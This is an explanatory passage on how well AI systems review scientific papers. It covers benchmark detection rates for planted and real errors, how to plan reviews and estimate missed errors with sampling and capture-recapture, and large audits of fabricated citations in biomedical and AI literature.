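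So when one of these systems makes a mathematical complaint, there is a fair chance that the formula is correct. The exact percentages are less certain than the detection rates because the clean copies are ordinary preprints that may contain real errors, and nobody had a list of those. The three AI judges that decided whether general complaints were justified also often disagreed. Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical complaints, which is not ideal because Skepthical was one of the systems being compared.

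False alarms also bother people who use these tools. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, put the reviewer OpenAIReview on the web. It comes from a University of Chicago group, not OpenAI, and the public version ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Visitors voted on 690 of its 27,587 comments, 407 in favour and 283 against. An AI classifier judged 109 of the disliked comments to be false alarms and another 49 to be trivial. People voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes are weak evidence about the rest.

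### Information that is missing

AI reviewers are bad at noticing missing sentences, which may not conflict with anything else in the paper the way a wrong number usually does.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so he made the set harder, partly by deleting text. He removed a statistical transformation that the analysis required from one paper, and the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated from another. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors in June 2026. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All the reviewers together found 93.

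The seven errors that no AI reviewer found were all omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted a paper's statements about pre-registration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data) and its statement that it reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and kept the one that worked, so a careful referee would ask about them. Litvak cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even with the original text beside them. A checklist of required disclosures is an obvious remedy, though his experiment doesn't show whether it would work.

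AI reviewers also make the opposite mistake and report something as missing when it is there. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected 260 comments from scientists about weaknesses in AI reviews, and 37 described this mistake. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper included an equation for that correction and several lines explaining it. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens when the text, supplements and code exceed what the model can hold, so it works from a summary that leaves out details.

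### Why the scores cannot be ranked

GPT-5.5 found 71% of Litvak's errors, and Nguyen and colleagues report 71.6% for their best reviewer, OpenAIReview running on the same model. Litvak calls the results very similar, but they agree mostly by coincidence, because both scores depend on which errors were planted. Litvak chose how difficult to make his errors, and the score would have been close to 100% if he had stopped at the first set. Nguyen and colleagues planted a different mix in papers from eight fields. Their reviewer found 85.2% of the errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers, so its total would have been lower if they had planted more of these small changes.

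Detection rates also depend on how many guesses a model gets. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant 713 errors in machine-learning papers, each undermining a central claim, then asked five models, including those two, to list the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5, the best of the five in late 2025, included the right passage in its first ten suggestions 39.1% of the time and in its first three 19.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three suggestions but behind it with ten.

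Most other benchmarks don't limit the number of comments, which favours reviewers that write a lot. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, while Reviewer3 made 125. Reviewer3 also scored low in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, finding 26.5% of the errors, but they point out that it aims to give authors a short list of priorities. Its low scores may mean that it misses errors or that it leaves out small ones on purpose, and these benchmarks don't show which.

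Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used a much stricter measure. They edited published AI papers so that a result, conclusion or main finding no longer fitted the rest of the paper. In one, they lowered a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807 without changing the conclusion drawn from it. They compared reviews of these papers with reviews of copies that had only harmless changes, such as British spelling. For every AI reviewer, the faulty logic had no significant effect on the average score, the tone or the number of comments about soundness.

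That experiment is mostly out of date, since its models included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. Its method can also count an error as missed when the reviewer mentions it in one line but otherwise writes the same review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a later test on 115 of the altered papers, which checked whether the listed weaknesses mentioned the planted error. Three systems built on Qwen3.5, a large model, mentioned it in 15% to 21% of cases. ProReviewer itself, a much smaller model trained for the task, mentioned it in 27%. It recorded some of the other errors in its working notes but left them out of the review, so it is worth reading the notes too when using such a system to look for errors.

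The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger ones have appeared since. The best current models probably find more errors, but a newer version doesn't always do better. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors, while the older Opus 4.6 found 59. The difference is small and could be chance, and Opus 4.8 also made fewer comments (227 against 310).

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

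The most serious objection to all these benchmarks is that their errors may differ from real ones. In most of them a language model wrote the errors, and it may tend to write the kind that language models notice. Litvak notes that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Some planted errors also aren't errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not wrong and 5 ambiguous. Litvak did not check all 100 of his by hand.

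The best evidence that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones comes from *Beyond Imitation*, by Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026). They built a reviewer on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. When they planted contradictions in the main claims of AI papers, at least one of the system's four reviews caught the contradiction more than 70% of the time. On papers withdrawn because of a mistake, the system identified the stated mistake 16% of the time, or 26% counting similar complaints.

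That is a large drop, but the two sets of papers differ in more than whether the errors were planted. The withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewer was designed for machine-learning conferences. Authors' explanations for withdrawing a paper can also be vague. One said only that Lemma 9 had a flaw. The reviewer had called the proof of Lemma 9 unconvincing, but the strict count treated this as a miss. The planted contradictions may also have been easier to spot because they read badly. Human raters found that 34% of a sample did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

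*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports another, more encouraging test on real errors, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 errors in the equations and proofs of 26 retracted papers. With the one-sentence prompt, the same model had found only 2.4% of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics and 11.1% in machine learning. An error that invalidates a whole paper may be easier to find than a changed sign. Some of the retraction notices may also have been in the model's training data. Google was testing its own model, and 29 errors is a small sample.

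So real errors are not always harder to find than planted ones, and nobody has a reliable way to convert the detection rate for one into the rate for the other. A reviewer that finds 70% of planted errors may not find 70% of the errors in the next paper. Comparing reviewers within one benchmark, such as the same model with two prompts, is safer because both face the same errors.

AI systems also do most of the scoring. This worries me less than the choice of errors does, because deciding whether a review mentions a known error is fairly simple.

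A member of the team behind the Zubeldia benchmark scored every review of one astrophysics paper without seeing the AI panel's verdicts. The human and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the human rejected, so the published rates may be slightly high. Zubeldia and colleagues also found no sign that the AI judges favoured reviewer models from their own company. The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more, as the gap between 16% and 26% for the withdrawn papers shows.

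### Reviews rated by 45 scientists

Kim and colleagues avoided both problems by using no planted errors and having people do the rating. They took 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, mostly Nature Communications, and collected the original referees' reports. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro then reviewed the preprints of those papers, posted before peer review. Forty-five scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it was significant and whether it came with enough evidence.

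On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the human referee whom the scientists rated best on that paper. Claude (53.1%) and Gemini (50.2%) did not differ significantly from the best human. All three models scored higher than the lowest-rated human (36.2%).

The AI reviewers' criticisms were correct 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the best human's. The AI reviewers made up for this with criticisms that the scientists considered more significant. But the scientists agreed least about significance. Two scientists rating the same criticism gave it the same level of significance only 60% of the time.

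The rules may also have helped the AI reviewers. Each could make at most five criticisms and had to support them with quotations, while human referees could make as many as they liked and averaged 8.8. A reviewer limited to five criticisms has good reason to leave out minor ones, which raises the share that count as significant, although Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the AI. The study measured the quality of the criticisms, not how many of a paper's errors the reviewers missed.

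### When reviewers find the same things

Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper. Two criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human referees and 5% for one human and one AI reviewer. Replacing one referee with an AI system would therefore reduce the variety of criticisms only slightly, but replacing all of them would reduce it a lot. For 83% of the human criticisms, the three AI reviewers together commented on the same part of the paper, but they made the same criticism in only 46% of cases.

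The limit of five criticisms may exaggerate the gap. Suppose two reviewers each make nine criticisms and have two in common. Then 2 of the 81 possible pairs match, or about 2.5%. If each reviewer cuts the list to four and keeps the two shared points, 2 of 16 pairs match, or 12.5%, although the reviewers agree no more than before. Human referees had no such limit, so the study can't show how much of the gap is due to the limit.

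Different models find different planted errors. Pooling six models raised the detection rate in the test by Nguyen and colleagues from 71.6% to 83.3%. Pooling every reviewer in Litvak's test raised it from 71% to 93%, while running the same model three times found no additional errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical was best at finding citation errors and Claude Code with the detailed prompt was best at finding errors in numbers. On both types, their detections overlapped barely more than chance would predict. Models may well agree about a paper's main weaknesses but differ in which small faults they find.

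Pooling reviewers' comments creates more work for whoever reads them. The eleven reviewers on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong.

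## Planning a review and estimating what it misses

A reviewer who reads a document through for mistakes usually cannot say afterwards which statements they checked and which they only read. A planned review therefore starts with a list of every checkable claim. The office manager's one-page trial plan makes at least eight such claims.

| Claim | If it is wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of records contain an error now | The sample size is wrong | Count the errors in a batch of old records |
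| The tool will reduce this to 4% | The trial may be too small, or larger than necessary | Ask the manager where the figure comes from |
| The formula suits this test | The trial has about a 55% chance of detecting the improvement, not 80% | Compare the result with statistical software |
| The formula gives 3,729 | The sample size is wrong | Recalculate |
| The code applies the stated rule | Records that score exactly 3 count as correct | Run it on scores of 2, 3 and 4 |
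| Harrow and Lindqvist's paper exists | The plan has no evidence behind it | Look it up |
| The paper reports fewer errors | The evidence may point the other way | Read its results |
| Twenty whole-number ratings average 3.48 | The pilot data are unreliable, but the trial can go ahead | Multiply: 20 × 3.48 = 69.6, which is not a whole number |

The list has separate items for the formula and its arithmetic because the formula is wrong even though its arithmetic is right. For the same reason, it has separate items for whether the paper exists and what it found.

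A claim that isn't on the list doesn't get checked. Zubeldia and colleagues found that most of the wrong citations Skepthical missed were missed because its list left them out. A simple program can extract every number, equation, block of code and reference for comparison with the list. It can't detect what the document omits, so the reviewer should also write down what a document of this kind ought to contain. The trial plan, for example, never explains how the manager will decide which records go through the tool. If the clerks choose, they may send it the easy ones, and then even a huge sample would prove little.

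The middle column helps a reviewer decide where to spend time. The formula deserves an hour of checking because an error in it could waste the whole trial. The impossible mean doesn't need that much time unless the manager wants to use the pilot ratings. When the consequences are similar, the reviewer should start with the claim that is more likely to be wrong, such as a finding credited to an obscure paper rather than a textbook constant.

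### Choosing a check for each claim

Reviewers should usually start with a mechanical check where one exists, because good writing can't influence its result. They can check a formula with a computer algebra program, a number with a short script, and a citation against the cited paper. But each check covers only what it is set up to test, so recalculating a number such as 3,729 doesn't test the formula behind it.

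AI reviewers are good at finding problems that take a lot of reading to spot, such as a threshold that differs between the text and the code. They are cheap enough to use on everything, including claims that have already passed another check. The problems they report also need checking, especially the mathematical ones.

That leaves people to check the claims that need judgement or outside knowledge, such as whether a fall from 5% to 4% is realistic. They should also recheck the few claims that would do the most damage if wrong.

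Making the important checks compulsory helps. Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper when doing so was optional, and a busy person may skip that step too.

### How many claims to sample

A long report can contain hundreds of claims, too many to check them all. A sensible compromise is to check every claim that the conclusions depend on and a random sample of the rest. The sample should be random because reviewers who choose the claims themselves tend to pick ones that are easy to check.

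Suppose a reviewer checks 30 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If 10% of all the claims were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors only 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% of the time. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%. The *rule of three* approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of claims checked. Lowering the limit to 5% takes about 60 claims with no errors, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

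Even a 10% limit allows up to 20 wrong claims in a document with 200. Sampling is much better at showing that a document is bad than that it is good. A sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including an error if 10% of claims are wrong, but only a 26% chance if 1% are. Finding one error in the sample raises the limit to about 15% and is a good reason to check the rest.

In a short document the limit is tighter, because the sample covers most of it. If a reviewer checks 30 randomly chosen claims out of 40 and all 30 are correct, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than two of the other ten are wrong.

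The calculation assumes that the check catches every error in the sample. If it catches only 60%, the limit for 30 apparently clean claims rises from about 10% to 16%. The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested AI code reviewers, one of which made 178 claims, none of them false. The usual formula would put the upper limit at about 2%, but Kwon declines to rely on it because the claims came from repeated reviews of eight files.

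### Recording what nobody checked

For each claim, the record should list the check, who or what did it, the result and anything still unresolved. Kwon recommends four possible results, taken from a system called FactReview: supported, partly supported, in conflict with the evidence, and inconclusive.

The record also needs a label for claims that nobody checked. In 16 of Kwon's runs, every reviewing model failed and the list of findings was empty. Kwon's software marked these runs "unreviewed". Without that label, they would have looked like reviews that found nothing wrong.

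The record should also include complaints that a reviewer made and later dropped. Dropping doubtful complaints makes the remaining ones look more accurate, but some of the dropped ones may have been right, and nobody can tell how many if the software deletes them.

### What remains after a clean review

Suppose a document contains 20 claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 64%. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims then reads the document and flags nothing.

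If 5% of claims are wrong, and a reviewer misses 40% of those and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones, then each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and missed (0.05 × 0.4) and a 90.25% chance of being correct and unflagged (0.95 × 0.95). The chance that an unflagged claim is wrong is therefore 2 / (2 + 90.25), or about 2.2%. Among 20 unflagged claims, the chance of at least one error is about 35%.

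If a second reviewer with the same abilities works independently and also flags nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. If the second reviewer has the same blind spots as the first, it stays at 35%, because the second review adds no information. Real pairs usually fall in between. Running the same model again is probably close to the worst case, since repeated runs caught nothing new in Litvak's test.

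The answer depends heavily on how many errors there were to begin with.

| Chance that each claim is wrong | Before review | One reviewer flags nothing | A second, independent reviewer also flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 8% | 4% |
| 5% | 64% | 35% | 17% |
| 10% | 88% | 60% | 32% |

The estimate also depends on the kind of claim. If all 20 claims are citations and the reviewer catches one wrong citation in five, roughly GPT-5.5's rate in astrophysics, the estimate rises from 35% to 58%. If errors tend to cluster, for instance because several claims rest on the same bad source, the chance of at least one error is lower but the damage may be greater.

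A team can estimate its starting error rate from past reviews, though not simply by counting flags. A reviewer with a 5% false alarm rate will flag about 5% of claims even if all of them are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. In terms of errors, it is

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

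If the reviewer above flags 10% of a large set of claims, about 9% are wrong. If it flags 6%, only about 2% are.

People have to label some claims by hand to measure the detection and false alarm rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the uncertainty to less than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labels. The labeled claims should come from the same kind of output as the claims under review. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one set of measured rates to two different models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence.

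### Estimating errors from overlap

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many animals in a second catch are marked. This method, *capture-recapture*, also works with two reviewers who read the same document separately.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so they probably found about half of all the errors. Since that half came to 10, there should be about 20 in total (12 × 10 / 6). Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

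This estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of errors. Suppose the document also lacks ten necessary sentences and neither reviewer notices. The counts are still 12, 10 and 6, and the formula still gives 20, but 14 errors remain unfound instead of 4.

This can happen even if the reviewers don't talk to each other or miss exactly the same errors. If each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 easy errors and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones, each will find about 11 errors. About 8 of those will be found by both reviewers, and nearly all of these will be easy ones. The formula then gives a total of about 15 errors, half the true number.

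Other problems push the estimate up. If one reviewer concentrates on citations and the other on formulas, they will find few of the same errors, and this small overlap will produce a high estimate of undiscovered errors. A team that divides up the claims can therefore use this method only if both reviewers check some of the same claims. Someone also has to remove false alarms and decide when two differently worded complaints describe the same error.

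Software engineers have tried capture-recapture since the 1970s. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested it on eight versions of requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Six to eight software professionals at a NASA centre read each version, which contained 15 to 29 known defects. Briand and colleagues then combined the readers' results in different ways to see what the estimates would have been with smaller teams.

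The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four readers, no version of the method met their standard for accuracy, which required estimates to be typically within 20% of the true number, with no extreme outliers. With three readers, the best version's estimate was typically 27% too low. They recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows for some errors being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with four readers, it takes the number of different errors the group found and adds three-quarters of the number that only one reader found. If four readers find 30 different errors, and 12 of those were found by only one reader, the estimated total is 39.

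AI reviewers cost little, so a team can now easily meet the minimum of four. But if all the models overlook missing sentences, adding a fifth won't correct the estimate of how many errors the review missed.

An estimate may be wrong without looking less precise. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to count actions by AI agents that were missing from several incomplete logs. When the logs lost actions independently, the 95% interval contained the true count about 95% of the time. In another simulation, the logs were 20% more likely to lose the actions that a third record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider.

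It is hard to say how useful capture-recapture has been in practice. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most studies had evaluated the estimates and that experience of applying them was still needed. Theodoro cites a more recent attempt to count labelling errors with AI judges, where the intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count. It is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. An estimate of 20 remaining errors is a good reason for another review, but an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the document has no errors left.

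### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors let a team measure its own reviewers' detection rate instead of borrowing one from a benchmark. They also give another estimate of how many real errors remain. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 9 real ones, the detection rate is 60%, so there were probably about 15 real errors and 6 are left. Harlan Mills proposed this method for software in 1972. According to Briand and colleagues, critics objected in 1984 that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which would make the estimate of remaining errors too low.

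The best errors to plant are therefore real ones from past work. For the NASA experiment, researchers put back defects that developers had made while writing the documents or had discovered later. A team that keeps records of its reviews can do the same with errors from its own AI system. If it has to invent some, they should be small and plausible. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives good examples, such as changing a "2.25× speed-up" to "2.5×" in the abstract only, or "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods".

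Some of the planted errors should be deletions, because AI reviewers are bad at noticing when something is missing. Each copy of a document should also contain only a few planted errors, which is why Zubeldia and colleagues spread theirs over three copies of each paper.

The test also needs clean copies, to measure false alarms, and someone to check whether each complaint about them is justified.

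The scoring also needs to be tested. Litvak's AI agent at first used overly simple methods to match comments to planted errors. Kwon originally scored by hand and found that the scores credited four empty reviews with six nonexistent findings in total. Kwon then switched to an AI scorer and tested it on 12 real findings and 12 others that small changes had made false. The scorer rejected all 12 false findings, accepted 11 of the real ones and gave no verdict on the other.

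Kwon had discarded an earlier version of that test because the labels revealed which findings were false. Even a perfect score on 12 items is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 25%.

### Enough documents, not just enough reviews

Repeating a review many times can make a test look larger than it is. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and had several AI procedures review each file three times, which gave 24 reviews per procedure. A procedure that took two passes over the code found the defect in 22 reviews, compared with 14 for a single pass. Treating all 24 reviews as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, which is below the common 0.05 threshold for significance. This means that a gap at least this large would appear 1.7% of the time if the procedures were equally good.

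But the reviews were not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and procedure, either all three reviews found the defect or none did. The second and third reviews therefore added little, and the test had closer to eight observations than 24.

In a file-by-file comparison, the two-pass procedure did better on five files and equally well on three. If the procedures were equally good, all five differences would favor the same procedure 6.25% of the time, which is the chance that five tossed coins all land the same way. The corrected p-value is 0.0625, so the result is no longer significant. The p-value for Kwon's other positive result, 18 detections against 9 for an outside tool, rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

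The two-pass procedure may still be better, since eight files are too few to show a moderate improvement. Assuming the better procedure never loses, Kwon calculates that an 80% chance of detecting an improvement would require 12 files if it wins on 60% of them, and 25 if it wins on 30%. Reviewing the same eight files more times wouldn't solve this.

Repeats are also useful because they show how much results vary by chance. Two of Kwon's procedures used identical instructions for their first pass, yet that pass found 15 defects under one procedure and 20 under the other. Their second passes added only three and two defects, respectively.

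### Test images in baggage screening

Airports have used planted errors in everyday work for years. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener spots something suspicious and presses a button, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was a test image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Airports use the images to measure performance, and the images also make threats appear more often, which should help screeners notice them.

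Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who caught more test images also caught more of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

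This is good evidence that planted threats can measure real performance, even though screeners at one airport had judged about a third of such images unrealistic. It doesn't show that the images improve performance, because every screener saw them.

Each screener had to see about 100 test images for the test to tell better screeners from worse ones with modest reliability (0.7, where 1 would be perfect). Decisions that affect someone's job require more. The number needed rose from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last six, because screeners were catching more of the images and their scores became harder to tell apart. They may have improved, or they may have begun to recognise images they had seen before. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average detection rate approaches 90%.

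A team could copy this system by planting an error in a few of the documents its reviewers see each week. It would tell the reviewers afterwards and remove the error before anyone uses the document. The reviewers should know that these tests happen, as the screeners did. A human reviewer who receives five planted errors a week would need 20 weeks to reach 100, but an AI reviewer could read 100 test documents in a day. The team could repeat the AI reviewer's test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

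## Checking references

A reviewer checking a reference has three questions to answer, each harder than the last. Does the cited work exist? Do the listed authors, title, journal and year match it? Does it support the sentence that cites it?

| Question | Steps | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Follow the identifier. If there is none, or it leads elsewhere, search several indexes for the title | Almost all of it, but a person should look at anything the software can't find |
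| Do the details match? | Compare the title, every author, the journal and the year with the publisher's record | Most of it, except near-matches |
| Does the work support the sentence? | Open the full text, find the passage, compare its direction and scope with the sentence | Fetch the text and suggest a passage |

The office manager's trial plan cites a paper by Harrow and Lindqvist. A search for the title would find the paper, and all the details would match. To learn that errors went up, the manager would have to open the paper and compare the error rates with and without the tool. Even a paper that did report fewer errors might be about hospital bills or a very different tool, which would make it a poor reason to expect a fall from 5% to 4% in this office.

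### Does the work exist?

Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. Biomedical articles usually also have a number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Following either takes seconds, but the reviewer has to check that the page that opens is for the cited article. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference in which a model combined the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

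A failed search is weaker evidence that a reference is invented than it seems. In January 2026 a preprint reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be found, and attributed this to AI. The version corrected in November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), puts the rate of invented references at 0.14%, or 13 out of 9,012. The original software read the references from PDF files and often added extra text to the end of a valid DOI, so the DOI no longer worked. İlter traced 731 of the 939 references originally flagged to the surveys' source files, and none of them was invented. The software also extracted no references from 16 of the surveys, which contained nine of the 13 invented references.

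İlter's new procedure keeps "not found" separate from "not checked", so a database that fails to respond no longer counts as evidence against a reference. Someone checking by hand should make the same distinction.

A search can also return an entry for a work that doesn't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them. Finding the work itself, or at least the publisher's page for it, is safer than relying on an index entry.

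### Do the details match?

Nine of İlter's 13 fakes combined parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One had the correct preprint number of a well-known paper on a method called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who followed the number would have found a real paper with nearly the right title. An automated comparison of authors exposed only two of the nine. The first automated pass counted eight of the 13 fakes as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones, so a person needs to read the partial matches as well as the failures.

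The full author list is the most useful detail to compare. Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models, released between 2023 and 2026, to supply missing references for passages from biomedical papers without web search. When a model's reference led to a real paper, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the authors only 51.7%. The model typically got the first author right and made up the others. A reader who checks only the first author and the year would accept most of these references.

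A wrong detail doesn't prove that AI invented the reference, because people make mistakes too. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, systematic reviews have found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, therefore counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains demonstrably false information and repeated manual searches fail to find the work.

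When a search is inconclusive, the supposed author can often confirm whether the cited work exists. Nature (2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across a citation of his work. The title resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the citation named Nature as the journal and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of Disability Studies Quarterly looked for supposed authors and wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work.

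### Does the work support the sentence?

Web search makes AI-generated references much more likely to be real, but it does less to ensure that they support the text. The Decoder reports a test in which web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of content unsupported by the sources from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search, the two rates were 6.4% and 51.6%. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. A reviewer of work by a model with web access should expect most of the references to exist and spend the time reading them.

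The abstract may not be enough, because it can leave out the cited result or describe it more favourably than the tables do. A keyword search can also find the wrong passage. In Harrow and Lindqvist's paper, a search for "lower" might turn up a sentence in the introduction about what they expected. The reviewer should check that the passage reports the paper's own result, and then whether the citing sentence changes the result's direction, its size or the people studied, or presents a correlation as a cause.

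Part of checking references can be mechanical. A reviewer can ask the AI system for the exact passage behind each citation, then search the source for those words. If the passage isn't there, something is wrong. Someone still has to decide whether the passages that are found support the claims.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, considers invented references a smaller problem than inaccurate or biased citations of real work. "We are far from being able to even detect them," he told Retraction Watch in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. That is too pessimistic, since the reviewing system required to fetch the cited papers caught about half of the planted citation errors. But nobody has checked for misused references on the same scale as the two large audits checked for invented ones.

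### 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. Some references match nothing for innocent reasons, such as a garbled title or an obscure journal, and the share that did so was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated the rise above that level as the share invented by AI, without trying to decide whether each reference was invented. By August 2025, their estimate had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

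They estimate from these rates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in the four collections in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined only a tenth of recent papers.

They call the estimate conservative because it counts only references to titles that don't exist. It would be too high if something other than AI had also made references harder to match since 2022. But the rate is higher in fields and papers with more signs of AI writing, so AI probably accounts for much of the rise.

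### The Lancet audit

Topaz's group counted individual fakes instead, in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet from May 2026. They also covered about 2.5 million papers, all from the freely reusable part of PubMed Central. These papers contain 125.6 million references, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), but the audit left out those without a PubMed identifier, and 97.1 million remained. HealthDay reports that 4,046 of the references, in 2,810 papers, were fabricated, meaning that they were in none of the databases searched. (Retraction Watch has 4,406, probably because someone swapped two digits.)

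One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026, or about 36 per 10,000. The better-known rise, from about 4 to 57 per 10,000 papers, must therefore be in the number of fabricated references, since some papers contain several. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), mistakenly treat this as a rise in the share of papers affected.

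The two audits' rates also differ by a factor of about 20. The Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. At the audit's average of 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013% of references, compared with Zhao's 0.27% for PubMed Central that August. The Lancet figure is almost certainly too low, because a made-up reference often has no PubMed number and so was not checked. As Practical Neurology notes, the group also checked how many of the references it flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references it missed. Zhao's estimate could be too high for the reason already mentioned. The real rate is probably between the two, and both audits found a steep rise.

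An audit of this size needs a very low false alarm rate. If software wrongly flagged 0.1% of 97 million genuine references, it would raise 97,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all 4,046 fakes, only 4% of its flags would be right. The problem is much smaller for someone checking one document. With 40 references per paper, the same software would raise one false alarm in every 25 papers, which a person could resolve in a few minutes.

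Most affected papers contain only a few fake references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of those in the Lancet audit had one or two, and Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Checking only a sample of the references can therefore easily miss them. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, a random sample of ten has only a 25% chance of including it. Since software can do most of the work of confirming that references exist, it makes sense to check them all for existence and to sample only when checking whether the works support the claims.

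### What moderators and referees caught

arXiv's moderators, who screen papers before they appear but don't systematically check references, rejected a disproportionate number of papers with invented ones. Zhao and colleagues still estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations got through. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into print, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still in the published versions.

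AI researchers did no better with their own conference papers. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company found 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them, each of which had passed three to five reviewers.

At the time of the Lancet audit in February 2026, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers, so readers can't rely on correction notices to identify fake references. The publishers weren't necessarily neglectful, because many of the papers were recent and many publishers probably didn't know about the fakes.

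### Newer models

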